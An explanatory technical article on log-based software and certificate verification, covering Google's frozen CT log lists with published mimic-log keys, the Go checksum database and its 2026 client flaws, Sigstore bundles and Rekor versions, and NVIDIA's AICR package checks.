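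In early 2023, about three and a half years after announcing the end of the v2 list, Google tried to turn it off, which broke all the affected apps for several hours. The library's author removed the dependence on v2 the same day, but that didn't fix apps that people had already installed. Google then postponed the deadline several times. DeBlasio told 方一格 that with each new deadline, another group of developers had just noticed the problem and wanted more time.

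The company first asked Google to copy the newer logs into the v2 list. DeBlasio refused, partly because old apps might not handle the entry numbers in SCTs from tile-based logs. The company then asked Google to remove the list. Its devices skipped the logging check if Google's server returned a response saying that the list did not exist, so removing it would have kept them working without the check. But the same response had broken other companies' apps in a way their developers could not fix, so Google needed a remedy that worked for both kinds of app.

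### Frozen lists and mimic logs

DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, announced the remedy on 22 January 2026. It works as follows:

1. Google stops adding logs to the lists that these apps receive. Everyone who requests the v2 list gets a frozen copy. For the current format, v3, Google's servers use details of the request, such as the name that the requesting program gives, to pick out apps that enforce logging. Those apps get a frozen copy, while monitors and certificate authorities still get the live list.
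2. Google adds two "mimic" logs to the frozen lists and marks them as usable. A mimic is only a pair of keys, with no entries, no tree and no server. Google publishes both private keys for anyone to download.
3. The company behind an old app uses those keys to sign two SCTs for its server's certificate, one from each mimic. The server sends them during the TLS handshake, or a certificate authority embeds them in the certificate.
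4. The app finds valid SCTs from two logs on its list and opens the connection.

An attacker can carry out the third step just as easily. Suppose an attacker breaks into a certificate authority and issues a certificate for a bank's server without submitting it to any log. The attacker then downloads the two keys, signs two SCTs and sends them in the handshake. The bank's old app accepts the certificate, and no monitor sees it. Chrome would reject the same certificate because its list does not contain the mimic logs.

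Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* warns that apps on the frozen lists lose the security benefits of logging, including those whose developers never use the mimics. The latter are the worst off, because an attacker can get past their check, while their own servers' properly logged certificates will eventually fail it.

How soon an app fails depends on when its server's certificate expires:

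| | v2 list | v3 list |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the frozen copy | Everyone who requests it | Apps that Google identifies as enforcing logging |
| Certificates that can no longer get enough SCTs from real logs on the list | Those expiring on or after 1 January 2027 | Those expiring on or after 1 July 2027 |
| The same limit for 90-day certificates | Those issued from 3 October 2026 | Those issued from 2 April 2027 |

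An app can fail well before these dates if its server gets a new certificate whose SCTs come from logs that are not on the frozen list. The cause may be hard to find because the app itself has not changed. The server's owner can delay the failure by asking the certificate authority to use logs that are still on the list. This option is almost no longer available for v2 apps, because new 90-day certificates have needed the mimics since early October.

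Seo Suchan, a participant in DeBlasio's thread, argued for a third mimic because an app that copied Chrome's rule exactly would require three SCTs for a certificate lasting more than 180 days. DeBlasio declined and told developers to use shorter-lived certificates. Rob Stradling of Sectigo, who had originally suggested the mimics, thought the old library required only two SCTs anyway. If he was right, a single certificate with three ordinary SCTs and two from the mimics would work in both current browsers and old apps.

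Sectigo planned to embed mimic SCTs for customers who asked for them, while Google's certificate authority had no such plans. DigiCert's *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* advises customers to remove the library rather than use mimic SCTs.

### The planned breakages of 2026

Google had no way to contact every developer who used the library, so it decided to warn them by breaking their apps for a few hours at a time. During each breakage, the frozen lists would contain only the two mimics. Apps whose servers already sent mimic SCTs would keep working, and the rest would lose their connections. The breakages would happen between 1 July and 1 November 2026, at most once every two weeks and for at most four hours each. That allows for nine breakages, or 36 hours in total. Google promised to announce the first on its policy mailing list, but not necessarily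 the others.

In early June the device maker asked Google for an exemption that would leave three particular logs on the list during the breakages. It wrote in 方一格 (2026), *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, that millions of older devices would lose their connections. DeBlasio refused, saying that Google had no way to check such claims. He also pointed out that one of the company's log identifiers belonged to a different log from the one named, and that the other two were not valid identifiers. Stradling searched the public logs for the timestamps in the company's message and worked out which logs it probably meant. He also warned that Sectigo's tool for embedding mimic SCTs might not be in use at any certificate authority by 1 July.

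The period for the breakages is over. It is unclear how many Google carried out or how many apps they affected.

### Android's built-in check

Google advises app developers to remove the library, use the check built into Android 16 and later, and not enforce logging on earlier versions. On Android 16, each app has to opt in to the check. Android 17 applies it to all apps by default, according to HTTP Toolkit's *Android 17 enables certificate transparency, and breaks custom CAs* (2026). Apps on Apple devices get the equivalent check without any work by their developers.

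This leaves people with older Android phones without a logging check in their apps. They lose little, since Google says the libraries "no longer offer any security benefit". The advantage of the built-in check is that the company that maintains the operating system is also responsible for the list. Developers who still want to enforce logging themselves must not use Google's lists. DeBlasio asks them whether they can commit to "running a proper CT log program". They would have to assess logs and keep their own list up to date, which few makers of apps or devices are likely to want to do.

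### What this means for long-lived hardware

A device that enforces logging against a list it cannot update will eventually stop working, unless someone makes the check meaningless. The device maker in the v2 case faced this choice, and both remedies it pursued, skipping the check and using the mimics, gave up the protection. According to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, Firefox and Edge, like Chrome, keep working by switching enforcement off once they are 70 days out of date.

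Even the mimics would not help a device with no network connection. They work because old apps download the list each time they start, which lets Google add new keys to it. Such a device, with its fixed list, would never receive those keys. For it to keep working, someone would have to keep signing with the key of a log it already accepts. Publishing that key would have the same effect as the mimics, and nobody could reverse it.

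Outdated lists of certificate authorities are also common, but they cause a different kind of failure. In *Trust Stores Are Dependencies Too*, Nesbitt (2026) examined 29 widely used software packages that contain their own copy of such a list. Of these, 26 included at least one authority that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had removed from its programme and whose certificate had not yet expired. One package released in September 2026 still contained a list from 2011. These lists can go unnoticed for years because authorities' certificates last for decades, so the software keeps working but trusts authorities that it should not. Logs last for months, so an old list of logs soon causes good connections to fail, which is more disruptive but also easier to notice.

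A fixed list also cannot keep up with sudden changes in cryptography. Google gave 102 days' notice that Chrome would stop trusting authorities with P-256 keys. A device that spends four months in a warehouse could miss the whole notice period.

### A device with its own log

Much of the trouble with Android apps arose because responsibility is divided on the web. Google decides which logs are on Chrome's list, log operators decide how long to run them, and certificate authorities choose logs that suit current browsers. The maker of an old device has little influence over these decisions. For a single-purpose device, the maker could instead run or contract for a log that records only the files the device is meant to accept. The maker could then keep submitting new files to the log that old devices accept, in a format they can read.

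It also helps if the files do not expire. A website needs a new certificate every few months, and the new one may come with SCTs from new logs. A device can check a firmware file's inclusion proof against the same checkpoint for as long as the checkpoint's signatures remain secure. A device that receives one new file a year therefore depends on the log only once a year.

For this to work, someone has to commit to running the log for the whole life of the hardware, even if the maker loses interest in the product or goes out of business. The log's key must stay secret and its signature scheme must stay secure for just as long. Nobody can guarantee that over ten or fifteen years, so the device also needs a safe way to accept a new log key, which is difficult without a network.

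Google's experience suggests that this last condition matters even for a log with one operator and one purpose. Google runs a public log for the installation files of its system services on Android. According to Google's *Log details*, the log used P-256 signatures until an update in the third quarter of 2026 and now uses Ed25519 signatures with a new key. By November 2026, Google had stopped adding entries to both the log's 2024 version and a replacement from April 2026. A device that had only the 2024 key could still check files from that period, but it would have to reject everything Google has logged since.

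## The Go command: refusing code missing from the checksum database

Google develops the Go programming language and also runs the Go checksum database, the log that Go's tools check, so Go avoids the divided responsibility that broke so many Android apps. Programmers share Go code in versioned units called modules, and a program called the go command downloads the ones a project needs. According to Go's page on the service, the go command has used the database by default since Go 1.13, released in 2019. It refuses to add a public module to a project unless the downloaded code matches an entry in the log.

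### What the database records

Before the checksum database existed, the go command trusted whatever code it received the first time it downloaded a module version. An attacker who broke into the server hosting the code, or intercepted the connection, could give one developer code that differed from everyone else's. In their design for the database, Cox and Valsorda (2019) therefore define the correct code for a module version as the code that everyone else downloads.

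This definition needs no signing authority. Authors don't sign their modules, and the only signature the go command checks is the database's signature on its checkpoints. Even the author cannot change a version once it is in the log.

A record contains the module's name, its version and two hashes. One hash covers all the module's files, and the other covers only go.mod, the file that lists the module's dependencies. When a developer requests a version that is not yet in the log, the database downloads the code and adds a record, so authors do not have to submit anything.

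The checksum database records a malicious version published from an author's stolen account just as it records any other version. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that the attacker cannot then hide or delete the record, so the module's maintainers can watch the log for versions they did not release.

Cox and Valsorda also considered doing without a log. A single trusted server could sign a certificate for each module version, but an intruder could misuse the server's key, as happened at DigiNotar. Alternatively, three or five organisations could run separate servers, and the Go command could accept a version if a majority of them agreed. That would cost more and would not reveal an attack by someone who had secretly taken over most of the servers. Cox and Valsorda chose a single log because it made attacks easier to detect.

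### One download, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to add version 1.5.2 of a module called rsc.io/quote to a project. The project's main folder contains a file called go.sum, which lists the hashes of the modules the project already uses. It has no line for this version, so the go command does the following:

1. It downloads the module, either from the author's code repository or from a proxy (a server that passes on copies of modules), and computes the hash of the files.
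2. It looks up the module in the database. The response contains the record, the record's number in the log and a checkpoint for a tree that includes the record.
3. It checks the signature on the checkpoint with the database's public key, which it already has. It does not ask for cosignatures from witnesses.
4. It checks that the checkpoint is consistent with the latest one stored on the developer's computer.
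5. It fetches the hashes it needs from the tree and checks that the record is in the log at the stated number.
6. It compares the hash in the record with the hash of the downloaded files.
7. If they match, it writes the hash to go.sum and uses the module.

If the hashes differ, the command reports a checksum mismatch, prints both hashes followed by a "SECURITY ERROR" warning, and stops. It also refuses the code if it cannot reach the database.

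For steps 4 and 5, the client downloads tiles, which are fixed blocks of the tree, and computes the proofs itself. A full tile covers eight levels of the tree and contains 256 hashes, or 8 kB. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, a typical proof for a log of 100 million records requires three full tiles and a small part of a fourth. An ordinary inclusion proof would take less than 1 kB, but full tiles never change, so clients and proxies can cache them and reuse them for other modules.

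The client also has to check the tiles, since they may come from an untrusted proxy. It first hashes the tiles along the top and right-hand edge of the tree and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. It then checks that every other tile hashes to the value listed for it in the tile above.

### The checkpoint on the developer's computer

The go command keeps the latest checkpoint it has accepted in a file. According to the Go (2019) source code for the client, a checkpoint for a larger log replaces the stored one only if the two are consistent. If a checkpoint describes a log of the same size or smaller, the client calculates the stored tree's root at that size and compares it with the root in the checkpoint.

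The checkpoint file is in a different folder from the downloaded modules and tiles. Developers often empty the folder of modules and tiles to free up space or fix a problem, and the go command's own cleaning function doesn't delete the checkpoint. The client loses its record of which log it was shown only if someone deletes the file by hand.

One of Go's automated test scripts acts out a split view. It uses a false database and a true one, which share a name and a signing key but contain different records:

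1. The client connects to the false database and tries to download rsc.io/quote. The false record contains the wrong hash, so the download fails. By then the client has already stored the false log's checkpoint, because the signature was valid and the record really was in that log.
2. The script deletes go.sum and connects the client to the true database.
3. The client tries to download another module, rsc.io/fortune. Nothing is wrong with this module, but the true log does not contain the history that the client stored. The client stops with the message "go.sum database server misbehavior detected!" and prints a proof.
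4. The script deletes the stored checkpoint and the cached data. The same download now succeeds.

In a real attack, the altered code would match the false record, so the first download would succeed. The developer would notice nothing until the client encountered the true log.

The printed proof needs more than the two signed checkpoints, because a log's root changes as the log grows. The client therefore adds the root that the newer tree had at the older size, and a consistency proof connecting that root to the newer checkpoint. Anyone can then verify that the database's key signed two incompatible histories, even if the server has gone offline. The operator could deny responsibility only by saying that someone else had taken over the system. A developer who deletes the checkpoint to clear the error, as in the last step of the test, also deletes part of the evidence, so it is worth saving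 the error message first.

### A client that sees only one version of the log

The stored checkpoint gives no protection the first time a computer contacts the database. If the checkpoint file does not exist, the go command starts from an empty log, and every log is consistent with an empty one. A build server that starts each job with a blank disk has this problem on every job.

A client also gets no warning if it sees only the false log, because every check passes. Witnesses could help, but the go command does not require their cosignatures.

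Cox and Valsorda instead rely on developers reaching the database by several routes. An attacker would have to control every proxy the victim might use, recognise the victim each time, and never show the false log to anyone else. Tiles make it harder to recognise the victim. If the database served ordinary proofs, it could give one developer only checkpoints with even log sizes and everyone else only odd ones. It could then recognise that developer by the log size in their next proof request. A request for a full tile does not reveal which checkpoint the client has stored.

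Developers can also compare checkpoints with an outside monitor. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) describes Source Spotter, which Ayer has run since 2020 to look for inconsistent checkpoints and for module versions with more than one hash. A developer can send it the stored checkpoint with a single command and, according to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, will get an assessment in reply. The go command does not send the checkpoint automatically, so a deceived developer may run the altered code long before making the comparison. An AI chip that stored a checkpoint but received every file through one supplier would have the same problem.

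### Working without a network

Most builds never contact the database. Once a module's hash is in go.sum, the go command checks later downloads against that hash. If the module is already on the computer, the build needs no network access. Developers normally keep go.sum with the project's source code, so colleagues who copy the project also get the results of the earlier checks.

A line in go.sum is weaker than a proof bundle, however, because it contains a hash but no signature, checkpoint or inclusion proof. Someone offline cannot tell from the file whether the database ever contained that hash. Anyone who can change both go.sum and the module can get altered code accepted. The file protects against later changes to the code only if the first check was sound and nobody has tampered with the file since.

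The go command stores the database's responses and the tiles it has used separately. It checks a stored response against the tiles each time it uses that response, so together these files work much like a proof bundle. The command sets no limit on the age of a checkpoint, and its check does not turn off after ten weeks as Chrome's does.

To add a new module on a network with no outside connection, a company needs access to the checksum database as well as a copy of the module. It can run a proxy that also relays the database. The go command first checks whether the proxy offers this service. If it does, the command sends all its database requests there and never connects directly. If the proxy replies that it does not, the command tries a direct connection, which fails on an isolated network. In principle, the relay does not need to be trustworthy, because it cannot forge the database's signature.

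The public database cannot download a company's private modules, and even a request for one can reveal a secret through the module's name. Cox and Valsorda give the made-up example "secret-machine.rsc.io/private/secret-plan". The go command will not look up modules that developers list in the GONOSUMDB setting. If developers forget to list a private module, the download fails and they have to correct the setting, but the first request may already have leaked the name.

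A proxy can prevent that leak. The Athens documentation page *Proxying a checksum database API* explains how to make this widely used proxy block requests about private modules. The build still fails until the developer also sets GONOSUMDB on their own computer.

Another setting, GOSUMDB=off, disables the database for all modules. The go command then accepts any module not listed in go.sum. Hockman warns in the documentation that this gives up the guarantee that everyone gets the same code. Users control both settings, so the check protects developers who want it but does little to restrain others. Hardware that must enforce a rule against its owner's wishes could not offer such a setting.

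### Stricter checks for toolchains

Since Go 1.21, the go command can also download and run a newer Go toolchain (the compiler and related programs) when a project states that it needs one. A malicious toolchain could take over the developer's computer at once and put a backdoor into every program it builds.

The go command looks up toolchains in the database even if the developer has set GONOSUMDB to cover them. With GOSUMDB=off, the toolchain download fails. According to comments in the Go (2019) source code, the command requires the database because go.sum cannot list toolchains, so there is no other stored hash to check them against. The command makes two exceptions, one for testing a toolchain from local files and one for Google's own proxy, which has to download each toolchain before the database can record it.

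The programmers considered a third exception, for developers who download directly instead of through a proxy. They rejected it because the download would then be only as secure as the website certificates on the developer's computer. After an incident like DigiNotar, an attacker with a forged certificate could have replaced the toolchain.

An offline computer can still run a toolchain it has downloaded before. Another of Go's tests gives the client an unreachable address for the database, and the toolchain runs because the database's response and tiles are still on disk. After the test deletes those files, the client tries to use the network instead of running the toolchain unchecked.

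Monitors can judge a toolchain better than they can judge most modules, because anyone can rebuild it from source and get an identical file. When a new toolchain appears in the log, Source Spotter builds it and compares the hashes. By October 2025 it had reproduced 2,672 toolchains, every one since Go 1.21.0. Google runs the same test, but Ayer argues that an outsider has to repeat it in case Google inserts a backdoor. His check shows that a toolchain matches its source code, but someone still has to read the source to find a backdoor there.

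Google could also send altered source code to Source Spotter alone. Ayer publishes the hash of each source file he builds so that others can compare it with their own copy.

### The flaw of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Go team released a fix for CVE-2026-42501, a flaw that let a malicious proxy bypass the checksum database. According to the advisory by Go (2026), the proxy only had to pass on a response that contained no hash for the module. It did not need the database's key or a false log.

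Suppose a project needs a newer toolchain and the developer uses a malicious proxy that also relays the database:

1. The proxy sends an altered toolchain.
2. The go command asks for the toolchain's record. The proxy cannot forge one, so it sends the genuine record of some unrelated module.
3. The signature is valid, the record is in the log, and the checkpoint is consistent with the stored one.
4. The command searches the response for the toolchain's hash and finds none. With nothing to compare, it finds no mismatch and accepts the download.
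5. It runs the altered toolchain.

An empty response had the same effect. The client's lookup function returned an empty list of hashes without reporting an error, and the code that used the list did not check for this. Witnesses and monitors would not have helped, because the log was genuine and the altered toolchain never appeared in it. Cosign, a program for checking signed software, had a similar flaw.

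The flaw exposed people who used an untrustworthy proxy or database. Cox and Valsorda had recommended combining Google's database with another organisation's proxy, so that an attacker would need to compromise both. Until the fix, an attacker who controlled only the proxy could deceive a developer who followed this advice.

Go 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 reject a response that does not contain a hash for the requested module. Developers had to upgrade the version of Go installed on their computer, because an old version told to fetch a fixed toolchain would have applied the same faulty check to that download. A fixed version checks every toolchain again before running it, so it refuses altered ones already on disk.

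Altered modules are harder to remove because the old command wrote their hashes to go.sum, which the fixed command trusts. The advisory therefore tells anyone who used an untrusted proxy to delete go.sum and let the fixed command recreate it from the database.

### Two more flaws in August

A notice from Go (2026) on 13 August disclosed two more flaws in the same check:

| Flaw | What the go command failed to check | Who could exploit it |
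|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42501 (May) | The response contains a hash for the requested module | A malicious proxy |
| CVE-2026-56865 (August) | Every tile matches the tile above it | A malicious proxy |
| CVE-2026-56864 (August) | The hash comes from the record in the log | A malicious database working with a proxy |

CVE-2026-56865 let a proxy forge up to two tiles, making a false record appear to be in the log. Cox had described the correct procedure in 2019, but the program did not apply it to every tile. Valsorda, who had helped design the database, found the mistake. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, marks all earlier versions of Go as affected.

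The older source code shows the cause of CVE-2026-56864. The client checked that the record was in the log, but then searched the whole response for the module's hash, including text outside the record. A malicious database could put a false hash there, and the client would use it even though no log contained it.

In all three cases the hash function and the signatures worked as intended, but the client left out a simple comparison. A device maker who adopts a similar check should test it with a valid record for the wrong file, an empty response, a forged tile, and a hash placed outside the record. Tests that use only honest servers would not include any of these.

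## Sigstore bundles: checking a log entry with no network

The Go command can check a module offline only if it has already cached the responses and tiles it needs. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, puts all the evidence about one signed file into a proof bundle, which the publisher can distribute with the file. The program that checks the bundle, called the verifier, needs no network connection if it already has the right keys. Sigstore lists several package repositories that use its signatures, including npm, PyPI, Maven Central, Homebrew and RubyGems.

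### Keys that last for minutes

Sigstore creates a new key for each signature, so signers don't have to protect one key for years as a conventional signing authority does. It relies on three services: Fulcio, a certificate authority that issues certificates valid for only minutes; a timestamp authority, which signs statements of when a signature existed; and Rekor, the log that records signatures. The Sigstore community runs public servers for all three, and anyone can set up their own.

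Sigstore's *Spec*, the specification for programs that sign and verify, describes the process:

1. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub, and receives a token.
2. The signer's program generates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the signer's identity. It also submits the certificate to a separate log of certificates and obtains an SCT.
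4. The program signs the file. It should destroy the secret key once it has finished.
5. It sends a hash of the signature to the timestamp authority, which returns a signed time.
6. It sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which returns the log entry and proof of logging.
7. It saves the results in a bundle.

Signing therefore requires a connection to these services, so an isolated site can check other people's bundles but cannot create its own with the public servers.

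### Inside one bundle

A guide for programmers by Sigstore includes an example bundle for version 1.3.0 of an npm package that is itself called sigstore. The main fields of a bundle, as Sigstore's *package v1* and Sigstore (2022) define them, are:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `mediaType` | The version of the bundle format |
| `messageSignature` or `dsseEnvelope` | A signature on the file, or a signed statement about it |
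| `certificate` | The signer's public key and identity, signed by Fulcio |
| `canonicalizedBody` | The text of the log entry |
| `logId`, `logIndex` | Which log holds the entry, and the entry's number |
| `integratedTime` | When Rekor added the entry |
| `inclusionPromise` | Rekor's signature on the entry, its number and the time |
| `inclusionProof` | The hashes leading to the root, the size of the tree and the checkpoint |
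| `rfc3161Timestamps` | Signed times from timestamp authorities |

In the example, the signed statement gives the package's name and SHA-512 hash. The certificate identifies an automated build workflow, `release.yml` in the GitHub repository sigstore/sigstore-js, rather than a person. It also records which version of the source code the workflow used. Rekor logged the signature on 18 April 2023 at 17:45:12 UTC.

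The verifier starts from keys in the trusted root, a file separate from the bundle. The trusted root is Sigstore's version of a trust policy. If the verifier took these keys from the bundle, an attacker could set up a false certificate authority and a false log and supply the keys for both.

In 2022, users had to either query Rekor or accept its signed promise to log the signature, much as Chrome accepts an SCT (Sigsum, 2022). Bundles in version 0.1 of the format can contain only that promise, while later versions require the inclusion proof. Sigstore advises verifiers to refuse version 0.1 in any software ecosystem that never produced such bundles, since an attacker could otherwise use the old format to avoid the stronger check.

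### The checks in order

The specification puts the checks in this order:

| Check | What the verifier does | What could get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | Verifies the signed time of the signature | A signature made with an old key after its certificate expired |
| 2. Certificate | Verifies that the certificate comes from Fulcio and was valid at that time | A certificate that the attacker made in someone else's name |
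| 3. Certificate log | Verifies the SCT in the certificate | A certificate that someone issued secretly with Fulcio's key |
| 4. Identity | Compares the signer's identity with the expected one | A file signed by any stranger with a GitHub account |
| 5. Inclusion | Computes the root from the proof and verifies the log's signature on the checkpoint | A signature that is in no log |
| 6. Log entry | Compares the entry's hash, signature and certificate with the file and the bundle | A genuine log entry for a different file |
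| 7. Signature | Verifies the signature with the key in the certificate | A false signature that the log operator recorded without checking |

The third check is weaker than the fifth because an SCT is only a promise to log the certificate. The specification allows an online verifier to fetch an inclusion proof for the certificate instead. A verifier with no network has to trust that the certificate was logged.

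Users have to tell the verifier which publisher they expect and which file they are about to install. Sigstore's Go library lets programmers turn off the publisher and file checks, but the options are named `WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe` and `WithoutArtifactUnsafe` as a warning. Even the logging check is optional under the specification, so a device maker who wants to reject signatures without proof of logging has to write that rule into the verifier's policy.

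Sigstore's own programs have sometimes left out part of a check. Miggo's *CVE-2024-54140* reports that the Java client did not properly verify the signature on the checkpoint, so an attacker could have supplied an inclusion proof for a tree that Rekor never published. The client also required Rekor's signed promise, which limited the damage. According to a notice on Sigstore's *rekor package* (2026), when users of Sigstore's command-line program, Cosign, skipped the log check, it accepted signatures even if an intermediate certificate, which links the signer's certificate to the root, had expired.

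### A genuine log entry for the wrong file

In January 2026 Sigstore fixed a more serious omission in Cosign, CVE-2026-22703. Under certain conditions, Cosign verified that Rekor had signed the log entry but did not compare the entry with the file, the signature or the signer's key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that an attacker who had stolen a key or taken over an identity could use this to hide a signature:

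1. The attacker signs a malicious file with the stolen key and does not send the signature to Rekor.
2. The attacker copies a genuine entry for some unrelated file from the public log and puts it in the bundle.
3. Cosign finds a valid signature from the expected publisher and a valid log entry, and accepts the file.
4. The publisher watches the log for signatures it did not make, and sees nothing.

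An attacker who took over an identity would normally need a new certificate from Fulcio, which would appear in the certificate log. Some publishers use their own long-lived keys instead. A thief with one of those keys would need no certificate and could avoid leaving any public evidence.

Cosign 2 was vulnerable with its default settings, and Cosign 3 was vulnerable only if users changed the defaults. The flaw affected copies of Cosign that took their keys from a trusted root, which is otherwise the recommended method. Sigstore had fixed the same mistake before, but programmers reintroduced it while reorganising the code. Sigstore has now added a test to catch the mistake if it happens again.

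MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity as medium, 5.5 out of 10, and lists no known exploitation as of 12 January. It lists versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as fixed. A medium rating makes sense because the attack requires a stolen key, but protection against stolen keys is the main reason to demand proof of logging, and the flaw removed that protection entirely. The Go flaw of May 2026 also came from accepting a genuine record for the wrong item.

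### Evidence of when someone signed

Suppose Fulcio issues a certificate that is valid from 14:00 to 14:10, and the signer signs a file at 14:02. Two years later, an administrator brings the file to an isolated site. The verifier there reads the signed time in the bundle and checks whether the certificate was valid at 14:02. If it used the current time, it would reject the certificate as expired. Because it uses the signed time, the check works even if the site's clock is wrong.

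The signed time also limits what a thief can do with the key. If the signer failed to destroy the key and someone finds it at 16:00, they can still produce a mathematically correct signature, but the verifier will reject it unless it comes with a signed time between 14:00 and 14:10. An honest timestamp authority will no longer provide one.

Rekor v1 can supply the time itself. The log's signature in `inclusionPromise` covers the `integratedTime` field, so changing the time invalidates the signature. Without the promise, the time is unsigned and anyone could have edited it, so Sigstore tells verifiers not to trust it.

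This arrangement relies on the log's own clock, which outsiders cannot check. Someone with the log's signing key could backdate an entry and sign a false checkpoint that contains it. Sigstore therefore recommended a separate timestamp authority even for v1. Rekor v2 makes one necessary because the log no longer signs times. An attacker who steals both an old signing key and the timestamp authority's key can backdate a signature, but still has to get it into the log, where the publisher can find it.

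### Rekor v1 and v2

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the new version for general use in October 2025. It stores the log as tiles, like the Go checksum database, which makes it cheaper to run. The differences that matter to a verifier or monitor are:

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signed time | The log or a timestamp authority | A timestamp authority |
| Proof of logging | A signed promise, an inclusion proof or both | An inclusion proof and checkpoint |
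| Online lookup by the verifier | Possible | Clients should not offer it |
| Finding entries | A search index and single-entry requests | Reading the tiles in bulk |
| Web address | One permanent address | A new address for each new log |
| Witnesses | Can audit the log from outside | The log is meant to collect their cosignatures |

Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to answer a signer because it adds entries in batches, but the signer then gets a finished inclusion proof. Sigstore tells publishers to store this proof with the file and discourages verifiers from calculating one later from the tiles. A revision of Sigstore's client specification has a rule against online lookups, which makes offline checking the norm. The rule also lets people check existing bundles while the log is unavailable, which was not always possible in 2022.

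Sigstore has dropped its plan to move all users to v2 and says its public service will keep v1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Quantum-resistant signatures will also require changes that older programs cannot handle, and the project would prefer not to disrupt its users twice. Publishers can still choose v2, and Cosign and the current clients for five programming languages can check its entries. A verifier for public software therefore has to support both versions, including two sources of time.

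### Whether clients check cosignatures

No Sigstore client appears to check witness cosignatures yet. When Sigstore released Rekor v2, it promised to add witnessing "soon". A checkpoint in a bundle can already contain extra signatures, but the verifier also needs the witnesses' keys and a quorum rule. Sigstore's *package v1* defines the trusted root format, which has no field for either. Sigstore's *package tlog* documents the Go library function that verifies checkpoints and inclusion proofs for both versions of Rekor. It accepts the log's key but has no input for witness keys.

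In a proposal still under discussion in December 2025, haydentherapper, a Sigstore developer, suggested adding witness keys and quorum rules to the trusted root. Witnesses would be divided into groups. Each group would have a rule for how many of its witnesses must sign, and another rule would set how many groups must meet their quorum. A verifier could then tolerate an outage at one organisation without counting several of its witnesses as independent.

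The developers disagreed about where to put the rule. haydentherapper wanted it in the trusted root so that the log operator could not quietly switch to a single witness under its own control. Any change there would be public and would need approval from several keyholders. Another developer thought that the trusted root should contain only keys and certificates, and that each client should control its own policy. A third considered separate client policies too complex, but doubted that the rule belonged in a file that the log does not read. In notes from a later conversation, haydentherapper added that verifiers would need old witness keys and old rules for as long as anyone wanted to check old bundles, so the file would grow over time.

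A split view remains possible until clients check cosignatures. Outside parties can audit Rekor, and Sigstore's *Rekor* recommends two programs for this, but an offline verifier does not receive the results. Requiring entries in two logs would help if different organisations ran them. Entries in v1 and v2 would not qualify, because the same operator runs both public logs and Sigstore's rules count each operator only once.

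### The trusted root and its offline copy

The trusted root lists the certificates of Fulcio and the timestamp authorities, along with the keys of Rekor and the certificate logs. It can also give the period in which each was valid. When Sigstore replaces a key, it keeps the old one in the file with an end date, so that verifiers still accept signatures made before that date but reject later ones that rely on the old key.

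Online clients get the file through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing signed updates. Cosign comes with a set of TUF keys, which it uses to verify the current trusted root when it fetches it. This route is separate from Fulcio and Rekor, so taking over one of those servers is not enough to make clients accept a new key.

GitHub gives instructions for checking *attestations*, the signed statements about how its users built their software, at an isolated site. An administrator with an internet connection has to download the bundle and the trusted root, then copy both to the site, along with the software and GitHub's command-line program. The program needs no further information to check the bundle.

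GitHub warns that the copied file has no built-in expiry date. Its effects depend on when someone signed the software:

| Situation | Result with the old file |
|---|---|
| Signed before the administrator made the copy | Continues to pass |
| Signed after the copy, before Sigstore changed its keys | Passes |
| Signed with keys that Sigstore introduced later | Fails |
| Signed with a key that Sigstore has revoked since the copy | Can pass, with no warning |

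Sigstore usually changes keys a few times a year, so an administrator who regularly imports new software will notice an old file when valid bundles start to fail. Sigstore's Rekor v2 adds another cause of failures because the project plans to replace the v2 log about every six months, and each new log has its own key. A revoked key causes no visible problem, so a site that rarely imports anything could go on accepting it for years.

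GitHub recommends making a new copy of the trusted root whenever someone brings new signed material into an offline site. This keeps the keys up to date, but the person carrying the files could replace the trusted root as well as the software, adding the keys of a false authority and a false log. The site needs a separate way to confirm the trusted root, such as comparing its hash with one that a second person obtained independently.

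Names can also go out of date. Suppose a company gives up its GitHub account name and a stranger takes it over, creates a repository with the old repository's name, and signs a malicious program there. The certificate contains the expected name, and an offline verifier cannot detect that the name has changed hands. GitHub's remedy is to compare the repository's permanent identification number, which the certificate also contains, with the number the site expects.

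### NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime

NVIDIA uses Sigstore for AI Cluster Runtime (AICR), a tool that produces configuration files for setting up clusters of AI servers. NVIDIA calls a set of these files a "deployment bundle", but I will call it a package to distinguish it from the Sigstore bundle that accompanies it.

According to NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, the tool checks packages offline by default. It hashes every file and compares the results with a list of checksums. It then verifies the signature on the package and a second signature, which shows that the copy of AICR that made the package came from NVIDIA's build system. The bundles already contain the inclusion proofs, so the tool does not contact Rekor. An administrator only has to download the trusted root before disconnecting.

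The result is one of four trust levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | verified | All checks passed, and the package uses no outside data |
| 3 | attested | The signatures are valid, but the evidence about AICR itself is missing or the package uses outside data |
| 2 | unverified | The checksums match, but there is no signature |
| 1 | unknown | The checksums are missing or wrong |

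Packages are unsigned unless their creator asks for a signature. To avoid rejecting unsigned packages, the tool by default requires only the highest level that each package could reach. An attacker could exploit this by removing a package's signatures, changing its files and recalculating the checksums. The package would then look as if it had never been signed, and the tool would accept it at level 2. An administrator can prevent this by adding `--min-trust-level verified` to the command.

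Even level 4 shows only that somebody used a genuine copy of AICR and signed the result, not that the right person made the package. To check who made it, administrators have to add `--require-creator` with the name of the person or build system they expect.

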